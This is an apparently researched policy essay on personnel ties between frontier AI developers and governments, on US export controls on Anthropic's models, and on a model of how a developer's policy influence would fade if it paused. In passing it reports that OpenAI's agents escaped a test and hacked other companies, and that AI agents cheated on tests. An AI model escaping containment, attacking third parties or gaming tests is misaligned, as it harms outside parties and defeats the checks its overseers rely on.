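The thaw did not last. On Thursday 11 June Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, phoned the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy was worried that people could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's two strongest models, Mythos and Fable. On Friday night the government imposed export controls strict enough that Anthropic took both models offline. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an administration official complained that Anthropic had known about the weakness and released the models anyway. The White House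 had threatened controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation it linked to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable. A source close to Anthropic said the company had already withdrawn the foreign organisation's access without needing a threat, and had never refused to fix the weakness.

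A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that it was still unclear whether the weakness was severe, and whether the administration was acting on security grounds, out of dislike for Anthropic, or both. Dean Ball, who had left the White House the year before and was joining OpenAI, saw a mixture of real concern about security, a lack of knowledge of frontier AI and some "political coloring", according to the notes to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Ball had little reason to make excuses for Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, traced the trouble to Anthropic's decision not to play by the new rules of Trump's Washington.

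The former government officials at Anthropic could not prevent any of this. One source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company and the White House seemed to speak different languages, and people who had worked for Biden were badly placed to help them understand each other. After the models went offline, Anthropic brought in a cybersecurity expert whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat", which made things worse. The lobbying studies found that contacts lose value when their party leaves power, and in a feud like this one they may even harm the company.

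The call that led to the controls came from a serving chief executive who could reach a cabinet member by phone. To resolve the problem, the administration arranged to meet three of Anthropic's senior technical staff, Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini.

### The ties that the White House accepted

Sacks co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures, whose investments include the defence company Anduril and the AI coding start-up Replit. He took the White House job as a special government employee, a part-time status with looser ethics rules. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, objected in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) that he had hundreds of conflicting investments in AI and cryptocurrency, and that special government employees are supposed to carry out policy rather than make it.

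The White House gave Sacks two written waivers in 2025, one for cryptocurrency and one for AI, after he sold many of his holdings. He then helped write the AI Action Plan, which called for removing "onerous regulation" of the industry he had invested in. He also helped reverse restrictions on selling American AI chips abroad while holding an investment in the company that makes Nvidia's chips, according to the Revolving Door Project.

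Sacks's defenders can fairly reply that the president knew who he was appointing, and that Sacks had no special loyalty to one developer. He had also declared and sold a great deal of his holdings. But an investor with money across an industry gains when the whole industry grows, so he has a steady reason to prefer light rules. Burns had the cleaner record, judged only by what each man gave up.

| Person | Company tie | Government role | What happened |
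|---|---|---|---|
| Collin Burns | Anthropic researcher until 2026 | Director of the US institute | Out within days |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021; Anthropic trustee until 2024 | Senior adviser at the US institute | Stayed; recused from testing in September 2026 |
| David Sacks | Co-founder of Craft Ventures | White House AI adviser | Served until March 2026, then joined the science council |
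| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz | White House AI adviser | Left in mid-2026 to start a policy institution |
| Michael Kratsios | Managing director at Scale AI | President's science adviser | Also co-chairs the science council |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Runs Meta | Member of the science council | Appointed March 2026 |

Krishnan also helped shape the Action Plan, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026). Kratsios came from a management job at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and also works for the Pentagon. His tie to the company matters more than it used to because senior officials of the US institute, which tests the industry's products, would report partly to him under the plan to move them into the White House.

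Sacks left the adviser's job when he reached the limit of 130 working days (Mitchell, 2026, *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*). He became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Trump promised in the order creating the council, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (White House, 2025), to bring together the best minds from universities, industry and government. By the Revolving Door Project's count, 12 of the council's 13 members are industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

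This autumn Trump asked that council for a report on the risks of AI. Advisory councils often include executives, and a risk report written without anyone from the industry would miss a lot. Still, the head of a company that trains frontier models is helping to advise the president on their dangers while keeping his job and his shares.

The administration has also arranged for many more company staff to enter government. Its US Tech Force, announced at the end of 2025, lets nearly 30 companies place about 1,000 employees in federal departments for two years each, according to *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from the German news site heise. Heise also reported that most of the companies had donated to Trump, directly or indirectly. In June 2026 the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directed the personnel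 office to expand the scheme for cybersecurity specialists.

### Who advises the president on AI

No former researcher from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic is known to have held a White House AI post under Biden or Trump, though a junior aide who had worked at one of these companies could have escaped notice. Biden's best-known AI advisers came from universities and think tanks, while Trump's came from venture capital, Scale AI and, in Ball's case, a think tank. In Britain, by contrast, Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI, advised one prime minister from Downing Street and kept an advisory role under the next.

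The Super Intelligence Force has not changed this. Its four leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, an under secretary of defence; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, according to TMZ's *President Donald Trump Reveals Super Intelligence Force Staff* (2026). Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

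Clayton, a lawyer who ran the SEC in Trump's first term, told the Wall Street Journal that the group had a lot of experience and diverse skills. Ferguson is also a lawyer, Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor spent years at Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that Krishnan came from. None of them has trained an AI model. Michael also led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic before they collapsed, so a former opponent of the company now sits on the body that coordinates the government's dealings with it.

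Personal relationships matter a great deal in this system, and they don't last. The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy* reported that chief of staff Susie Wiles coordinated the departments that deal with AI for about eight months. Wiles had no background in AI, but she took Bessent's worries about Mythos and the financial system seriously and helped reopen communication with Anthropic, according to Axios's *Inside the White House's AI power center*. By November, Stephen Miller had replaced her.

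Miller then pushed out Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked developers to withhold their models from British testers. *Trump replaces cyber chief after week of Tech Chaos* (Hanson, 2026) quotes one White House official as saying that Cairncross "lacked the strong cyber credentials to perform the job". Other sources called the departure amicable. If the official was right, the White House had begun to value technical credentials seven months after it turned away Burns, who had them.

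### Fellows and the donors behind them

Technology money has also paid for people to enter government without working for a company first. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, federal agencies can borrow staff from universities and non-profits, which usually keep paying them. Non-profits such as the Horizon Institute for Public Service also support fellows who work on technology in agencies and congressional offices. Much of the money for this comes from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

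The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) traced one such chain. Jason Matheny, who founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, joined the Biden White House in March 2021. He used the personnel act to bring in Ben Buchanan from CSET. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021.

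Buchanan then helped design the limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies in 2024 about fellows of this kind. He said there were reasonable concerns that they were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and claimed that large AI companies were using the arrangement to advance an anti-competitive agenda from inside the administration.

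Buchanan replied that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also pointed out that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them.

Open Philanthropy began funding CSET in 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, so it cannot have started in order to help that company. The chip limits also had support in both parties from people with no link to Moskovitz, and Buchanan might well have argued for them whoever had paid for his old research centre. The money probably made it easier for people who already worried about AI and China to have careers in policy. That gives a donor's ideas more influence in government, and Cruz was entitled to object to it, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone was working for Anthropic.

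In 2025 Moskovitz moved an Anthropic stake reportedly worth about $500 million into his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. He no longer profits personally from that stake, but the charity gains if Anthropic does well.

Complaints about advisers' company ties have become partisan, as the dispute over chip exports shows. The Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, scrutinised an adviser who wanted to restrict sales and whose old research centre depended on an Anthropic investor. The Revolving Door Project, on the left, scrutinised one who had money in chip manufacturing and wanted to allow sales. Both complaints are reasonable, but they would be more persuasive if the same people had made both.

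### The US institute after Burns

Fall had a conventional background for a government science manager. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, then spent almost four years at MITRE, a non-profit that does technical research for the government. He had never worked for a frontier developer. When he arrived, the institute could still publish its work, and on 1 May it released an evaluation of a new model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

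Within weeks the institute lost much of its freedom to act. Trump's executive order of 2 June told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the institute, and it emerged that officials had told it to stop publishing its findings.

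Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked them to let the institute keep working alongside the NSA and to publish its research as far as possible. Budd argued that open results help American researchers, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had shown businesses the risks of using Chinese models. The administration was therefore giving up something useful to its own side. Keeping some tests secret makes sense for security, because a detailed account of what a model can attack may help attackers. But the institute's findings on Chinese models had already been public for months without any obvious harm.

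Fall resigned in July. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University who had become head of the parent institute on 30 June, took over as acting director. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November. By then the institute had its new name, which included "Super Intelligence", and a White House office had asked the institute's staff to report to it informally. Congress had started asking in August why the public reports had stopped, and OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News.

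Critics of the new arrangement worry that political appointees could alter or bury the institute's findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit research group, told the Associated Press that the country needs nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such bodies. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an institute with a bigger budget and the president's attention would have more to lose by reporting something he did not want to hear. Trump has called growing fears about AI a hoax.

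### What an expert can do in such a body

A skilled tester at the US institute can still find weaknesses and tell the developer, which makes the product safer whether or not the public hears about it. The tester can also explain results to the NSA or the White House, if asked. But the events of June suggest that officials making the biggest decisions may not wait for an answer. The controls on Anthropic came the day after Jassy's call, in a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fall's recorded technical meetings all took place after that.

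A published assessment from the institute could have helped both sides then, by showing whether the weakness was serious enough to justify the controls or minor enough to give Lutnick a reason to lift them. Burns would have brought the kind of knowledge of frontier AI that Ball complained the government lacked. It is unclear whether anyone would have listened to a former Anthropic researcher about Anthropic, and the one-year rule would probably have kept him out of the matter anyway.

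Political control also changes the kind of bias to look for. The research on patent examiners suggests that officials go easy on companies they hope to join. After the Burns case, a tester who came from Anthropic has a reason to be hard on the company, to avoid looking disloyal, while a colleague from a company in political favour does not. This is speculation, since nobody outside the institute can compare its unpublished results. The ethics rules would not address such a bias, because they cover personal stakes, and fear of losing one's job to politics is not a stake in any company.

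UK AISI doesn't have much more legal protection than its US counterpart, since it is part of central government and answers to ministers. The two differ mostly in how their governments have behaved so far. The British institute published its Mythos results within six days, and its directors wrote a worrying letter that the prime minister read out to MPs. A different prime minister could stop both practices without changing any law.

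The US institute will also find it harder to hire. Researchers who consider leaving a developer to join it will know that Burns gave up his shares and lost the job within a few days, and that the president's advisers may object to a former employer they praised a year earlier. People with no recent company ties, or from a company on good terms with the White House, take less of a risk. They are not necessarily worse at the job, but relying on them shrinks an already small pool of candidates.

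Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make the institute a permanent part of its parent body, according to MeriTalk. That would make the institute harder for a president to abolish, but it would not protect the director unless the law also set a fixed term and required the institute to publish its findings. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Their Senate majority will be able to block the president's choice of national cyber director but not the choice of institute director, which does not need Senate approval.

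## Whether influence would outlast a company's place at the frontier

In April 2026, federal agencies were testing Anthropic's Mythos model while the White House was turning away Collin Burns, who had just left Anthropic to run the government's testing body. If governments generally want a company's models more than its researchers, a developer that stopped training new models would soon have little to offer them, even if many of its former staff held government jobs. Anthropic has made a similar argument as one of its reasons for not promising to pause unilaterally.

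### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic made the original argument in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that it had to work on the strongest models because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability, and because some safety methods, such as debate, work only on large models. It also thought that if future models turned out to be very dangerous, someone would have to show this convincingly, which would also require large models. In the worst case, where nobody can make such systems safe, Anthropic saw its role as gathering the evidence and sounding the alarm so that the world's institutions could act.

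Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and "advance the public benefit".

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice once a few candidates do this. He thinks this approach works better for the leading company because it has more influence on the others, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In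 a footnote, he adds that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading.

None of these texts states outright that governments would stop listening to a company that paused. Amodei's mechanism works mainly on rival companies, and the 2023 argument is mostly about research and evidence. The claim that a developer without frontier models loses its say in policy goes further, and Amodei's footnote suggests a milder loss. A company deciding whether to pause might accept losing a third of its influence to slow a dangerous race, but if it lost all of its influence, it would be unable to persuade anyone else to slow down.

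Some critics reject the argument altogether. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He did not want the industry to police itself. On this view, it is a problem when a government listens most to the leading company, and the company's wish to stay in the lead does not solve it.

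Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff were "locked in a race to get there first", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). He attributed this to a theory that no rival would act as responsibly. Any company can believe that about the others, and if two developers each sincerely think they are the responsible one, neither will stop.

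In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) asked how far the company had benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned. Officials who relied on the old promise have a reason to trust the next one less, whether or not the company is at the frontier.

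Recent history doesn't fit very well either with the strong claim that influence depends on being at the frontier. Anthropic was at the frontier throughout its quarrel with the Trump administration, and that position brought it plenty of official attention but little sympathy. METR has never trained a frontier model, yet its idea of a safety framework reached Californian law and the EU's code of practice.

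METR did need a developer to try the idea first. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop and pitch these policies in 2023 and later joined Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) described one goal as creating a testbed, because regulators can more easily require something that several developers already do. A frontier company can help by showing that a practice works, but the practice can survive even if the company stops demonstrating it.

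### A simple model of fading influence

If a developer announced that it would train no more frontier models but kept its existing products and most of its staff, some of its influence would fade faster than the rest.

Pre-release access would end almost at once, because there would be no more releases. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reviews an American proposal that would require the US institute to evaluate each frontier model before its release. Under that proposal, a developer with nothing to release would have no more evaluations scheduled. Testers might still want to study its last model, but only until a rival's model overtook it.

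Alumni would leave government more gradually. If each of them has the same chance of leaving in any given month, the number still in post after t years is:

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/T)

N₀ is the number of alumni at the start and T is their average stay in years. If ten alumni stay two years on average and none are replaced, the exponent after three years is −1.5. Since e^(−1.5) is about 0.22, about two of the ten remain.

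The two-year average is an assumption, but it is close to the time served in the best-known cases. Irving spent a little over two years at UK AISI and Leung about three. Christiano tested models at the US institute for a little over two years, but Burns lasted a few days. If governments instead hired everyone on fixed two-year terms with evenly spread starting dates, the number would fall in a straight line and reach zero after two years.

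The alumni's technical knowledge would also go out of date while they were still in post. Their contacts at the company would become less valuable when those contacts controlled less of what the government wanted, much as Washington lobbyists lost revenue when the senator they knew left office. Ideas that had already become law or common practice would last longest. The table gives illustrative numbers for each part of this influence, with its level just before the pause set at 100.

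| Part of the influence | Assumption | At the pause | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release access | No new models to test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alumni in post | Average stay of two years, no replacements | 100 | 61 | 22 | 8 |
| Technical knowledge per person | Halves every year | 100 | 50 | 13 | 3 |
| Technical knowledge of all alumni in post | The two rows above multiplied together | 100 | 30 | 3 | 0.3 |
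| Contacts | Half lost at once, the rest as alumni leave | 50 | 30 | 11 | 4 |
| Ideas in law or practice | 5 per cent a year repealed or replaced | 100 | 95 | 86 | 77 |

Estimating the total requires guessing how much each part matters. Suppose a company's influence is 40 per cent access, 25 per cent technical knowledge, 15 per cent contacts and 20 per cent adopted ideas. After three years it keeps about 20 per cent of its original influence, with 17 points coming from adopted ideas. If the shares are instead 10, 15, 15 and 60, it keeps about 54 per cent, with 51 points coming from adopted ideas. The result depends almost entirely on how much of the company's influence had become law or habit before the pause.

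Whether influence lasts also depends on the kind of law it shaped. President Biden's order requiring developers to report their largest training runs lasted about 15 months before his successor revoked it. A statute is harder to undo. If governments dropped 20 per cent of the ideas each year instead of 5, the second company would keep about 33 per cent of its influence.

The assumption of no replacements is probably too harsh. If r alumni join government each year, the formula gains a second term:

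N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/T) + r × T × (1 − e^(−t/T))

With one recruit a year, almost four alumni, instead of two, are in post after three years, and the number eventually settles at two. A pause might raise recruitment for a while, because researchers who want to work on new models would leave and some would prefer a government job to a rival's offer. But people who left years after the pause would bring outdated technical knowledge.

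### Why influence might last

Once adopted, ideas can gain defenders who owe nothing to the company. The lead lawmakers behind three states' frontier AI laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) in September, citing reports of AI agents that cheated on tests and hacked real companies. They have staked some of their own reputation on the laws and would have reason to defend them even if every developer that once supported the laws lost interest.

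Anthropic's changes to its own policy provide a partial test. State laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, an idea Anthropic had backed, stayed in force after the company withdrew the central promise of its own framework. But the laws never included that promise, which had made the idea demanding. California requires a developer to follow whatever framework it has published, which leaves the company fairly free to write a weaker one.

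Some people have gained standing by leaving frontier companies. In October 2026 the speaker of New York City Council, Julie Menin, asked Coxon to testify at a hearing on AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Also due to speak were a former Google DeepMind researcher and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people only after Menin's office warned that they could face subpoenas.

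Kokotajlo is the more informative case because he had been away from OpenAI for more than two years. By then his knowledge of its models was out of date, and his standing came largely from his forecasts. Coxon had resigned only weeks earlier, so it is too soon to say whether people will still want to hear from him in 2028.

A company that pauses may also be more believable. When AI companies warn that their technology could threaten humanity, sceptics have suspected a sales pitch, as Huamani (2026) noted in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. A company that only wanted to advertise its models would not stop making them. But a pause convinces people only if the company gives up a lot, and a developer that has already fallen behind gives up little. Officials might reasonably suspect it of presenting a commercial failure as a matter of principle. So the claim that a company needs to be at the frontier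 is partly right, since a pause is most persuasive when the company has a lead to lose.

Karnofsky doubts that one company pausing alone would persuade many people. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that a particular risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused at that point would probably seem to be crying wolf. Karnofsky accepts, though, that pausing alone to sound the alarm might one day be the best option.

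He wrote that before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked other companies. After that, a developer that paused could have pointed to a real attack. Amodei had changed his mind by that September, when he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023 but that the industry should do it now.

Short pauses seem to do little harm to a company's place at the frontier. Sam Altman said the hacking incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). By 28 August the company was training a model significantly stronger than any it had released, and UK AISI tested its Astra model in September. Because the pause was short, the episode doesn't show what two years away would do.

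### Why it might not

Amodei's case for slowing down includes a strong argument that knowledge ages fast. He compared studying the alignment of 2023's models to trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria, because those models could not act in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. If he is right, what a researcher learned at a developer before leaving in 2023 no longer matters much. He also wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors. Halving every year could therefore be too generous an estimate for technical knowledge.

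Leung left OpenAI in 2023, and her influence in the British government grew for the next two years. Irving left DeepMind the same year and was soon helping to get the technical wording of the Seoul commitments right. In government they probably relied on knowledge that goes out of date slowly, such as how developers make decisions, what to ask them for and which assurances to distrust. An official could also learn much of this in government, so the knowledge would last, but over time less of it would come from the former employer.

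Governments want to test the newest models. British ministers lobbied Washington to restore UK AISI's access, but governments would not lobby like that for a model from two years earlier. A company that fell behind the frontier would also lose its chance to explain its next model's weaknesses to officials before the press reported them, which is much of the value of regular contact with a testing body.

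If a company fell from the frontier, its rivals would take over much of its role. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over contract terms, OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement it had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand employees of those two companies urged their employers to resist the military's demands, so Anthropic's position had spread to its rivals' staff even as their management negotiated to replace it. Recruitment would probably shift to rivals too. The Institute for Security and Technology counted roughly five frontier labs, so if one left the frontier, a testing body that wanted someone with current experience would have to hire from the others.

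The closest precedent for a company leaving the frontier is Inflection AI, one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of its staff, and Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses. Governments did not exclude it immediately, and it signed the Seoul commitments two months later. But since then Suleyman has had a much larger public role at Microsoft than Inflection has had in policy. Inflection is a weak guide to what a deliberate pause would do, because it left for commercial reasons and was never as prominent as OpenAI or Anthropic.

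### Whether alumni serve their old employer

Former employees in government are often not assets to the company, although the model has so far counted them all that way. Suppose that on some question, such as compulsory testing, four of the ten alumni agree with their old employer, three disagree and three have no strong view. The company's net support is one person, which falls to about a fifth of a person after three years. The alumni could be very influential throughout without the company gaining much.

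Coxon is the most public recent example of disagreement. He researched how to train models for three years, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic, and gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*.

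That was a lot of influence for someone with no public office, though it has been slower to change the law. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI, but House Republican leaders showed no sign of treating the matter as urgent. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

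Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. So Coxon shared his colleagues' fears and disagreed with them mainly about whether to keep building AI.

Within a week, Amodei published his essay calling for a slower pace. Coxon's resignation may have led him to publish sooner, but he had been worried for some time and gives other reasons in the essay. If Coxon had an effect, a departing critic influenced the company's position, which is the reverse of what people usually fear from the revolving door.

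Public resignations exaggerate how many alumni disagree with their former employer, because people who leave contentedly don't announce it as widely. The people who resign publicly are also a different group from those who join testing bodies. Irving was uneasy about doing safety work inside a company, but he did not denounce OpenAI or DeepMind when he moved. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill might hesitate to hire somebody who had. The former staff most likely to get government jobs are therefore probably friendlier to the companies than former staff in general.

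#### The employee letter

A larger group of current staff signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026. They asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A copy of the list saved on 28 July by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. The total had passed 1,300 by September.

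Nearly a quarter of the early signers stayed anonymous, which suggests that some of them thought signing might hurt their careers. But the statement was not much of a challenge to the companies. Senior executives signed it, and OpenAI said in a response, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Current and former employees had gone further in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (June 2024), which asked the companies not to punish people who criticised them over safety.

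The 2026 signers argued that no single company or country can slow things down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They did not ask anyone to stop. Their argument is also Anthropic's reason for not pausing by itself. It may be correct, and people can reach it without loyalty to an employer. But a signer who later joined a testing body would probably bring the assumption that a slowdown has to cover everyone, and might not think to ask whether one company should go first. That could protect a company's interests even if the signer felt no duty to protect them.

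If every developer slowed down, no company would fall behind the others, so the question of lost influence would mostly disappear. The claim that a company would lose influence by leaving the frontier concerns a developer that stops alone.

### What a company could do before a pause

If the model is right, a developer planning to stop should turn as much of its influence as possible into law and practice while officials still want to talk to it. Anthropic has already made part of this case in *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, arguing that putting safety frameworks into law would stop developers from later withdrawing voluntary disclosures. This would especially help a company that expected to leave, since the law would still bind its rivals after the company could no longer shame them by example. Anthropic has since said that disclosure is no longer enough, and in *Policy on the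 AI Exponential* it also asked Congress not to override state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong.

A developer about to stop frontier development could also give testing bodies lasting access to its final model, along with the training details that UK AISI's researchers normally don't see and an account of where its safeguards failed. Testers could keep learning from this material for years, although the developer would have to trust governments to protect the files from theft.

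Announcing in advance what would trigger the pause would help keep the decision from looking like an excuse for falling behind. But GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that it had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could reduce that problem by making the judgement themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to admitting such evaluators, and it has begun working with them. According to Amodei, a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

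A company could offer to pause if others did too. Anthropic's scaling policy includes a limited version of this, with commitments that apply only if the company is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A company gives up little by making such an offer if nobody accepts it, so officials would be right to treat it as weaker evidence of concern than an actual pause.

Helping staff move into government is the most delicate option. A developer could promise in advance that anyone who leaves for public service will still receive their unvested shares. American rules are strictest about payments that a company decides on after it learns of a particular government job, so a general promise made before anyone applied might avoid the longer recusal period. The promise would remove an obstacle for people like Burns, who gave up his shares. But it would also look like a company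 placing its people in government, and if the shares' value depended on how well the company did, the officials would have a direct stake in its success. Paying cash on the same terms for every public employer, with the company having no say over who goes, would avoid most of these problems.

Under the definition Wei and colleagues use, this kind of preparation becomes capture when it produces a policy that serves the company against the public interest. A developer about to pause has an unusual motive to lobby for a rule that slows its rivals, because the rule would protect its position during the pause. Suppose it lobbied in the spring for a limit on the pace of AI development without mentioning its plans, then stopped training in the summer. The limit might still be a good law, but ministers would have weighed the company's advice without knowing its main interest in the limit.

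Telling officials privately would solve that, but Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since November 2026, and officials who knew of a planned pause would have information that could move the price. Announcing the pause and the proposed rule together would avoid this problem and let rivals and critics such as Karpf argue about both. The rule should also bind the company if it goes back to training frontier models. If it asked for an exemption then, people would find it hard to believe that it had paused for safety.
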